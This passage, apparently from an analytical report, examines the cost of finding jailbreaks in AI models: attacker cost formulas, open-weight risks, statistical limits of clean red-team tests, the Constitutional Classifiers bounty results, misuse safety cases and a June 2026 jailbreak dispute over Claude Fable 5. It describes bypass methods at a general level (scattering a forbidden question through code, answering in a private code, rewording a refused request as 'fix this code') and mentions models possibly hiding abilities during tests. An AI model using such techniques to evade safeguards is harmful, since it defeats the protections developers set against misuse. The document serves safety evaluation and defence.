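A jailbreak that was already public worked on the older system in the top row, but the experts had to develop their own for the newer one. The ratio is about 42, just above the threshold of 39 that applies if each figure comes from a single search. The ratios for topic and provider are about 30 and 10, so on that strict test they could be luck. In practice they shouldn't be read that way, because the institute can explain both. Companies build some filters for biology alone, and some companies spend far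 more on safeguards than others.

More capable models are not much harder to jailbreak. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The R² was 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies recalls that people expected smarter models to recognize jailbreaks by themselves, but says that targeted investment has made most of the difference. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if the filters around it don't improve too, which is the kind of gap the filter theorem relies on. A buyer therefore needs a measurement for the particular model and topic, because a high benchmark score or a good result in biology can't substitute for one.

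All these times measure how long it takes to get a model to comply. AISI warns that compliance may be a poor guide to risk, because it doesn't show whether the answer is correct or whether a novice could use it.

### A simple cost model

What an attacker pays for each use depends on how often the jailbreak works after someone has found it. Let S be the search cost, n the number of uses before the developer patches the technique, and u the cost of each use. Then

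cost per use = S/n + u

At an assumed wage of $200 an hour, a seven-hour search costs $1,400. An attacker who uses the result once bears all of that. If 1,000 people share the result and use it once each, the search comes to $1.40 per person.

People rarely split the bill so evenly. More often, one person pays the $1,400 and posts the result, and everyone else pays only u.

Patching lowers n. If the developer blocks the technique after 20 uses, the search costs $70 per use instead of $1.40. Publicity helps the developer, who can read about a public jailbreak along with everyone else. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret may get to use it for longer but has nobody to share the cost with. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock response programme for new jailbreaks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), retests old ones on each new model. Jailbreaks that aren't patched can keep working on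 later models, as the public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor did, unchanged, on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A patch may also be incomplete. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that, after the June dispute over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the technique in question in over 99 percent of cases. If 1 percent of attempts still got through at random, an attacker would need about 100 attempts per success. At $2 an attempt, u would rise from $2 to $200. But if the 1 percent consisted of particular wordings that always got through, anyone who found one could reuse it for $2 each time.

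Account bans add a cost to each attempt, including failed ones. Suppose an account costs $10 and lasts for five attempts. The 100 attempts in the last example would use up 20 accounts, adding $200 per success. Bans also make the search itself more expensive. At one ban per 100 requests, a search as long as Trajectory Labs' would use up 65 accounts. Testers who work with the developer's permission presumably don't face this cost, so their search times understate the total cost to an outsider.

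If jailbreaks are narrow, one search doesn't find everything an attacker needs. For a project that requires ten kinds of forbidden help, one universal jailbreak might cost $1,400, while ten narrow ones at that price each would cost $14,000. OpenAI relies on this in biology, where it worries less about a single bad answer because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps, which gives the safeguards many chances to intervene. The jailbreaks that Trajectory Labs reported were narrow. Each worked only for its own task and took a lot of manual work.

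An attacker may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. If a plan needs ten right answers and each answer is right 90 percent of the time, the plan is right about 35 percent of the time. If each is right 50 percent of the time, the plan is right about one time in a thousand. Even a specialist can misjudge a result. Kovacs, writing for SecurityWeek, describes a researcher who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but the case shows how much people can disagree about what counts as a success.

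This barrier is much weaker in cybersecurity, where an attacker can run an exploit and see whether it works. It is getting weaker in biology too. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with access to a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, compared with those who had only the internet.

The extra costs fit into a longer formula. Let a be the price of an account, k the number of uses before a ban, v the cost of checking an answer, and r the share of answers that are right. Then

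cost per right answer = (S/n + u + a/k + v) / r

The next table works through it with invented but plausible values: S = $1,400 and u = $2 throughout.

| Situation | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker, one use | 1,400 + 2 | $1,402 |
| 1,000 uses before a patch | 1.40 + 2 | $3.40 |
| 20 uses before a patch | 70 + 2 | $72 |
| The same, with a $10 account lost every 5 uses | 70 + 2 + 2 | $74 |
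| The same, with half the answers wrong and a $500 check for each | (70 + 2 + 2 + 500) / 0.5 | $1,148 |

With these values, bans hardly matter once a jailbreak works reliably, and checking the answers costs far more than finding the jailbreak. An attacker who can check answers for free would pay $148 instead of $1,148. A risk assessment that counts only the search cost can therefore be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

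### Why released weights remove most of the barriers

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights so that anyone can run a copy, but then can't patch those copies or ban the people who run them. AISI notes that basic techniques remove a model's trained refusals cheaply, and that users can switch off any filters around it. In the formula, a/k disappears and n has no limit, so S/n shrinks towards zero as more people use the result. The summary of Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. That ratio understates the difference because it compares single searches and leaves out how long the results last.

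The attacker still has to pay for computing and check the answers. The model's limits also remain, though they give less protection than they used to. In July 2026 AISI reported that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays at its current size, strong safeguards on a closed model keep a given cyber ability hard to get for about half a year. AISI calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare.

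One safeguard that might survive a model's release is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never acquires the ability. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if someone trains the model further.

### How long a measured cost stays valid

A measurement of the effort needed to find a jailbreak applies to one model, one set of safeguards and one kind of searcher, and all three change. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once software can do part of the experts' work, an older estimate in expert hours no longer reflects the least effort a search requires. New safeguards can increase that effort, as they did between the system that took 10 minutes to jailbreak and the one that took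 7 hours.

Ordinary software offers a longer record of searches becoming cheaper. A flaw in old code stays there until somebody fixes it, so any fall in the cost of finding it comes from the searcher. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported that the model had found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that human reviewers had missed for 27 years. The run that found it cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost under $20,000, and nobody could have predicted which one would succeed. The search cost was therefore closer to $20,000, less the value of the runs' other findings, which is still a small sum for a flaw that had gone unnoticed for so long.

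Anthropic then gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing so they could look for flaws in important software. The blog of Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm, cites The Hacker News in reporting more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, of which 1,094 had confirmed ratings. The count is second-hand, but the gap between the two numbers is plausible, because when a model can produce candidates easily, people still have to check them, and checking takes more effort than producing them.

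OpenAI's results support the same conclusion. During a test on recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, GPT-6 Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In another test, it found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and built a working exploit within 12 hours. Irregular, a security firm, solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges with Astra and 34 with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that each success with Astra cost about a third as much as with Sol, assuming the same price per token. If the cost of a $1,400 search fell to a third with each new model, the search would cost about $52 after three models. Nobody has shown that jailbreak costs fall at this rate, but an estimate that is two or three models old deserves little trust. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the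 seven hardest challenges.

Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, show how little time defenders can have when searching for flaws takes little effort. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026. Researchers had reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web. TechTarget later reported that word had leaked early and that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, amid fears that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before the fixes were in place. By 26 October, SC Media UK had reports of successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but none of mass exploitation. The flaws could have been found before the audits, but now everyone else knew that they existed and roughly where to look.

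A cost estimate should state its date and the exact version of the model and its safeguards, and it should describe the searcher. It should lapse when a better attack method appears, when attackers gain access to a more capable model, or when someone releases or steals the target model's weights. December's cryptographic findings came from models that the public could not use, which suggests that outsiders may not know about the best searcher.

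### Whether fixing one flaw changes anything

Security researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether finding flaws does any good. Eric Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) makes the sceptical case. If a program contains many flaws, an attacker is unlikely to find the same one as a defender, so fixing the flaw the defender found prevents few attacks. Attackers can also use the announcement of the fix to break into machines whose owners haven't installed it. Rescorla examined public records of flaws and could not rule out that people kept finding them in a given program at a constant rate, as one would expect if each discovery hardly reduced the number left to find.

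Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws, all equally easy to find, and defenders fix 100 of them. If an attacker then tries one of the original flaws at random, there is a 1 percent chance that it has been fixed. If the program had started with 120 flaws, the chance would be 83 percent. So the value of a fix depends on how many flaws remain and on whether attackers and defenders tend to find the same ones.

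Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found some evidence against Rescorla in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD and found that reports of flaws in its oldest code were becoming less frequent. The decline was slow, and the median lifetime of such flaws was at least 2.6 years. Mythos Preview later found a 27-year-old flaw in the same system, which shows that flaws can remain even when reports of them are falling. The remaining flaws may simply have taken too much effort for the searchers of the time to find.

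Jailbreaks seem numerous as well. AISI says one exercise with Gray Swan, aimed at AI agents, identified 62,000 vulnerabilities. Many of these may be variations on a few weaknesses, so it's unclear how many separate repairs a developer would need. By Rescorla's argument, patching them one by one would achieve little. But the argument is weaker when some flaws are much easier to find than others, because defenders can remove the easy ones first. The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours is consistent with this, since AISI still found a jailbreak but could no longer use one that was already public.

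A fix can also cover more than the example that prompted it. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI built the set from attacks designed to defeat earlier models, so the comparison favours Astra. But half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise one attacker's style.

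### What defenders gain from cheap search

The sceptical argument is weaker when flaws take little effort to find, for two reasons. Defenders can find a larger share of the flaws, and if both sides use similar models, attackers and defenders are more likely to find the same ones. In the example with 10,000 flaws, defenders who fixed 9,000 would stop the random attacker 90 percent of the time. They would still have to keep up with new code, and the attacker would need only one of the 1,000 flaws that remain.

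Developers have another advantage when they search their own products for jailbreaks. OpenAI's red team can read the model's private reasoning and the internal policies of its safeguards, which helps it understand why an attack failed, while an outside attacker has to guess. A developer should therefore find more jailbreaks than an attacker with the same $1,400 of effort, at least while the weights and policies stay private.

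Anthropic has tried to use its access rules to give defenders of ordinary software an advantage. Claude Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code for any user, because the people who maintain a program usually have its source. Anthropic blocks the same work on compiled programs, the form in which most companies sell software, because attackers more often have only the compiled version. The distinction is less useful for open-source software, since attackers can read that source code too.

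Finding a flaw before attackers do helps only if the fix reaches users in time. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards off, a set of crashes from Firefox 147 whose causes Mozilla had already fixed in the next version. The model produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials, though the test setup lacked some of the browser's usual defences. Anyone still running Firefox 147 would have depended on those defences. A browser maker has to get each fix onto millions of machines, while the developer of a hosted chatbot can patch a jailbreak for every user at once by changing its own servers.

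## Drawing conclusions from a search that found nothing

When a developer's testers find no serious jailbreak, their failed search usually supports a narrower conclusion than that nobody else will find one. How narrow depends on how the testers chose what to try.

### What n clean tests show

In the simplest case, a tester draws n queries at random from those that users will send, runs each one once and sees no failures. If a fraction p of all such queries fail, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. This chance drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. It is even lower at higher failure rates, so the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

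After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion queries. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that. The tester would need three billion clean tests to bring the upper limit down to one expected failure per billion queries.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose a tester runs 100 prompts 100 times each, and 1 percent of all possible prompts fail every time. There is about a 37 percent chance that the tester's 100 prompts include none of the failing ones, and repeating them doesn't change that. For these failures n is 100, not 10,000, and the limit is 3 percent. Another assumption is that the tester recognises every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

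### Looking beyond the sample

Prompts that look equally safe in a single test can differ greatly in how often they get a harmful answer. One might get a harmful answer once in fifty tries and another once in a million, but a tester who runs each once will probably see two refusals. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this probability, which they call the elicitation probability, for each query they test. They study how the highest value grows with the number of queries, and use this to predict failures in a much larger set.

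Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest value to expect among n queries. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

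log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting S equal to 1/n and solving gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

(The paper prints a minus sign before b, which appears to be a slip.)

Under the formula, the logarithm of Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10^-6 among 100 queries and 10^-4 among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the forecast is that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

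| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 0.065 |

If a tester has 1,000 queries and none of them works more often than about once in 10,000 tries, the tester would predict that a million queries will include one that works about once in 15 tries.

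The same curve gives two other forecasts. One is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some level, such as one half. The other is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once, which is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of seeing at least one failure can be high even if each query is unlikely to elicit one. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent.

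### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues' main tests concerned instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote large numbers of queries designed to get these instructions. The researchers then measured how likely four Claude models were to give one particular harmful answer to each query. They chose a fixed answer because its probability can be calculated in a single step, while estimating the chance of any harmful answer requires many samples. They used the results from 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

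The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86 percent. A simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. It gave too low a value 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the Gumbel method, and a forecast that is too low gives the developer false confidence.

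However, some forecasts were far off. The average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If 72 percent of the forecasts were off by less than one power of ten, the rest must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, a factor of about 3,000. A single forecast of this kind is weak support for a decision to release a model.

The method did better in a smaller and more realistic test. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or more responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a keyword specific to the substance. The average error was a factor of about 1.5 (0.17 powers of ten). In another test, they gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the worst case were again close, though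 such answers may not reflect what a model would do on a real task.

All these forecasts covered at most about three orders of magnitude, because the researchers had to check them against a real count. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extending the line twice as far, with no real count to check it against. Others have since built on the approach. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines risk estimates for individual queries to estimate the chance that the worst of n unseen queries exceeds a chosen level. The paper tests this on 7,725 queries, using 30 percent for estimation and the other 70 percent to represent deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the Gumbel method outside language models and uses further training to make an agent's worst failures easier to forecast.

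### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate the probability that a model's output has a given property, when the input distribution is specified exactly but the probability is too small to measure by sampling. The paper points out that n random samples can't distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20 if n is much smaller than 10^10, because in both cases there will almost always be no samples with the property.

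The researchers used very small language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a particular token being the model's top choice for the next token. They used eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code, and chose tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find those probabilities, they ran each model on 2^32 inputs (about four billion). Each estimation method was then limited to 2^16 runs (about 65,000).

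Two of the four methods use importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare event is more common, and corrects for the change. If an input is 10,000 times more common in the new distribution, each time it triggers the event counts as 1/10,000 of an occurrence. Both methods use the model's gradients, which show how changing each token would affect the output, to decide which inputs to favour. The simpler method treats each position in the input separately. The other changes one token at a time in a guided random walk, so it can also find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

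The other two methods record the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs and extrapolate from them, without looking for hits. Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits each set of activations into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real samples into about four billion artificial ones. It assumes that the two parts vary independently, which may be false. The last method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

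Importance sampling did best, with its simpler version ahead on the smaller models and its random-walk version ahead on the larger ones. Quadratic Logit Decomposition came next, and the bell-curve method was barely better than guessing the same number for every token.

The ranking is less useful for well-hidden failures, because importance sampling works only if it finds some inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that hash as zero. Treating the outputs as random gives an estimate of about 2^-256. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the extrapolation methods because it is possible to estimate an output's probability without finding an input that produces it.

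In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often does return zero for the rarest tokens. They also object that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't know. Their own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as a one-in-a-billion probability is the product of nine one-in-ten probabilities. It was more accurate than Quadratic Logit Decomposition on two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could score better because it tends to overestimate. A tester looking for catastrophic failures may reasonably prefer that bias.

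None of this work is close to estimating the chance that a leading chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent. The models are tiny, the event is the output of a single token, and the inputs are mostly random strings.

### Why an attacker breaks these estimates

Every estimate so far applies to a particular source of queries, and an attacker is a different source. Suppose one sentence jailbreaks a model, and ordinary users type it once in a hundred billion queries. Random testing will almost certainly miss it. The failure rate is tiny for ordinary users but 100 percent for an attacker who finds the sentence and types it every time.

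Sampling more queries does little to rule out attacks that adapt to the target model's responses. In the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, a model wrote the harmful queries without seeing how the target responded. Real attackers read the refusals and change their approach, so their hundredth query comes from a different distribution than their first. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and leave adaptive attackers to later work.

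Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution that gives every possible input some probability, which in principle includes the attacker's prompt. But if the tester samples uniformly from the 10^100 prompts of twenty tokens, a single working jailbreak would raise the failure rate from zero to only 10^-100, and the estimate would have to be precise enough to detect that difference.

Many published defences have failed under stronger testing by people who adapted their attacks to the defence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats this as typical.

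### The Constitutional Classifiers tests

Cunningham and colleagues work at Anthropic, whose defence, Constitutional Classifiers, went through a similar reversal. It uses two filters, one that reads the user's input and one that reads the model's output as it appears. Developers write a constitution listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model uses it to generate training examples for the filters.

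*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first large test. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 took an active part over two months. To earn the top prize of $15,000, a participant had to find one jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports they submitted had answers to all ten questions.

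Sharma and colleagues list several weaknesses in the test. The prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary users' requests, so nobody could have offered it as a product. Many of the better reports exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers that earned points without being very useful. Participants also got paid for answers with half the detail, so they had little reason to look for anything better.

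Anthropic then opened a demonstration version to the public for a week in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. The filters held for five days. During the last two days, four participants got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be a borderline case.

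The public test involved nearly twice as many people but probably not more hours. It also differed in that all its questions were about chemical weapons and an automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, feedback that real attackers wouldn't have. So the two results can't simply be added together.

Even so, the two results don't conflict. The 3/n rule works for hours as well as for queries, if discoveries come at random at a steady rate. Finding nothing in 4,720 hours limits the rate to about one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours, and the public test's rate of one in 3,700 hours is within that limit. If one per 3,700 hours were the true rate for both systems, a search of 4,720 hours would find nothing about 28 percent of the time. The first test was good evidence that universal jailbreaks were hard to find, but not that none existed.

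### The system that replaced it

Anthropic has since replaced this design, after further testing showed that attackers could scatter a forbidden question across a long piece of computer code, or get the model to answer in a private code that the output filter couldn't interpret without the question. The new system, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, reads each answer together with the question. A probe on the model's activations checks all traffic using little compute and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier.

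The developers got another misleading result when they tested an intermediate version. Participants in a bounty programme sent 569,000 queries and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets the model to answer every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. But a footnote in Cunningham and colleagues' paper reports that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the number of queries had mattered less than who was sending them.

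Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that attackers spent more than 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts against the final version of its filters. They found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic says this is the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities of any system it has tested. In a month of real use, the filters refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries.

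That comparison rests on very small numbers. The intermediate version had five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up one or none about 48 percent of the time. Even at the rate Cunningham and colleagues measured for the older design, 13 in 695,000, the chance would be about 12 percent. The final version may well be stronger, but this count alone is weak evidence of that. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours limits the rate to at most about one per 570 hours. The original prototype had a tighter limit simply because it was tested for longer.

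### What would prove absence

For one prompt, a program can sometimes prove that a model won't produce a harmful response, as long as very unlikely responses don't count. Lin, Suri and colleagues call this the jailbreak oracle problem in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*. The inputs are a model, a prompt, a method of drawing tokens, a judge that decides which responses are harmful, and a probability threshold. The problem is to determine whether any response the judge calls harmful has a probability of at least the threshold.

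A search for such a response can finish because the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one. At most 1,000 responses can each have a probability of one in 1,000 or more. Adding a token to a response never makes it more likely, so a program that builds responses token by token can drop a partial response as soon as its probability falls below that threshold.

Any particular long response is extremely improbable, so a fixed threshold would rule out nearly all of them. Lin and colleagues therefore let the threshold fall with length:

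τ(n) = ε × L(n)

Here L(n) is the average probability of the first n tokens of a response, and ε is a number the tester chooses. With ε = 10^-4, the search includes responses up to 10,000 times less likely than typical ones of the same length.

The program BOA first draws ten responses at random. If none is harmful, it explores the tree of possible responses, starting with the branches a judge model rates most promising. The search can end in three ways. It may find a harmful response, which shows that one exists. It may run out of branches, which proves that no response above the threshold is harmful by the judge's standard. Or it may run out of time, in which case a harmful response may still exist among the branches it did not explore.

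BOA's searches often ran out of time. Lin and colleagues gave it ten minutes for each of 128 harmful prompts. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, it found harmful responses to 31 prompts, ran out of time on 89, and finished the other 8 without finding any. On the version with 70 billion parameters, it found harmful responses to 17, ran out of time on 53, and finished 58 without finding any. Reporting only that BOA "found no jailbreak" for 97 prompts on the smaller model would hide the fact that 89 of those searches never finished. The first version of the paper, *LLM Jailbreak Oracle* (2025), treated every negative answer as provisional, while the later version separates finished searches from interrupted ones.

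Even a finished search can miss a harmful answer, because it considers responses one by one and the same harmful instructions can be worded in a huge number of ways. A billion wordings with a probability of 10^-12 each would add up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful answer, although each might fall below the threshold. The result also holds only for the sampling settings used in the search. On the smaller Llama 3.1 model, BOA found nothing for 30 of the 128 prompts under the default settings but found harmful responses to them under other settings.

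The method doesn't extend to all prompts. It relies on the probabilities of the responses to one prompt adding up to one, which means that only a few responses can be likely. No such rule limits how many prompts can work, and every prompt could have a harmful response with a probability of one half. A program also can't discard a prompt because it begins harmlessly, since the next few words may turn it into a jailbreak. The only general method left is to check prompts one at a time. At ten minutes each, even a million prompts would take one processor up to 19 years, so a proof for all prompts would still have to come from how the system is built.

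### The form of a defensible claim

Developers usually need to show only that the people they worry about are unlikely to find and use a jailbreak, not that none exists. A safety case is a structured argument for this kind of limited claim. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes a British defence standard's definition, which requires evidence that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

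*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) sets out a safety case for an imaginary developer whose model could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer wants to show that the model adds less than a threshold T to the expected harm. Its three main claims are that the only serious risk comes from the model helping novices along one route to harm, that this risk stays below T with the safeguards in place, and that the safeguards will stay in place for as long as the model is in use.

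Clymer and colleagues define the attacker as a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they count an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer then hires a red team that is more skilled than these novices and has at least the same resources and information. Its members earn large sums for getting past the safeguards and hold no shares in the company, so they gain nothing by failing. Each member tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many they obtain over time.

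Constant account bans would interrupt this work, so the developer doesn't ban the red team. Instead, it tells red team members when they would have lost an account and adds the time they would need to get a new one. A separate team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks.

The next step turns hours into risk. Let Q be the number of requests a novice makes per day without safeguards, and E(r) the extra time it takes to get r requests past them. The model assumes that a novice with safeguards in the way reaches the same chance of success as before, only later:

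p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

For example, a novice who makes 5 requests a day needs 20 days to make 100 requests, or 60 days if getting past the safeguards adds 40. Suppose ten novices try each year, and all of them would spend 20 days but only one in ten would spend 60. Suppose also that an attempt has a 5 percent chance of success if it gets all 100 answers and no chance otherwise. The safeguards then reduce the expected number of successes from 0.5 a year to 0.05. The developer compares this with the expected number if the model didn't exist, because some novices might succeed without it.

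A red team can miss a jailbreak that someone else finds after release, so the argument doesn't rely on one failed search. The red team keeps working while the model is in use, and it may look for jailbreaks on the internet and buy them on black markets, as a novice could. If the estimated risk approaches the threshold T, the developer promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example values, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to make use of the answers.

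The next table sets out the limits of this claim beside those of the claim that Anthropic's first test supported.

| Part of the claim | First Constitutional Classifiers test | Example safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 183 active participants | novices in the relevant field |
| Access | chat with the model and a description of the filters | an ordinary account, which the developer can ban |
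| Budget | about 4,720 hours in total, for prizes of up to $15,000 | less than $30,000 and the time a novice would be willing to spend |
| Period | two months | continuous testing, with a forecast one month ahead |
| What the attacker must not achieve | one jailbreak that answers ten questions in half the usual detail | additional expected harm above T |

The universal jailbreak found in the public test would have refuted "this system has no universal jailbreak", but it did not refute the claim in the middle column, which was about other people, other questions and an earlier period. Writing down the claim's limits also shows that it leaves out experts and states. The safety case covers them only by assuming that the model adds no serious risk in their hands. If that assumption is wrong, the red team's results are not evidence that the model is safe for them to use.

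Much of the rest depends on judgement too. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and for many steps the only evidence they list is "expert assessment". They also assume that the AI model behaves in tests as it does in use. That assumption would fail if the model were hiding abilities, and developers need to check it again for each new model. Still, a critic can challenge a specific number, such as the $30,000 or the 40 days, and see how much the conclusion changes.

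The one-month response transfers to other dangers less well than the rest of the argument. It works because the imagined harm takes weeks or months of repeated help. If a jailbreak let someone cause the same harm within a few days, the developer would learn of the jailbreak too late to prevent the harm. Clymer and colleagues leave that case open.

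## Deciding what one jailbreak justifies: the Claude Fable 5 suspension

A safety case sets out in advance what a developer will do if someone finds a jailbreak. Anthropic and the United States government had not agreed on such a plan when Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model went offline worldwide three days after its release and stayed offline for nearly three weeks.

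### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive security work.

The launch documents already showed that Fable 5 could be jailbroken. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, points out that Anthropic's own model card reported that the UK AI Security Institute had succeeded within hours. So the Amazon report added one particular technique, which turned out to be very simple, rather than the first evidence that a jailbreak existed.

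On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to put both models under export controls. Axios' *Scoop* reported that Anthropic would need a licence to supply them outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening, although the government had not asked it to cut off Americans.

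In the weeks of talks that followed, officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique.

### What "fix this code" produced

The public knows the Amazon report mainly through Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first bug bounty. Anthropic gave her a copy and asked for her opinion. She describes the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers told Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, a less capable Claude model, to look for security problems in open-source code with publicly known flaws and in new code where they had planted flaws. Fable 5 declined.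 The plainer request "fix this code" worked, and the researchers turned the models' output into scripts that test the fixes, which took several manual steps.

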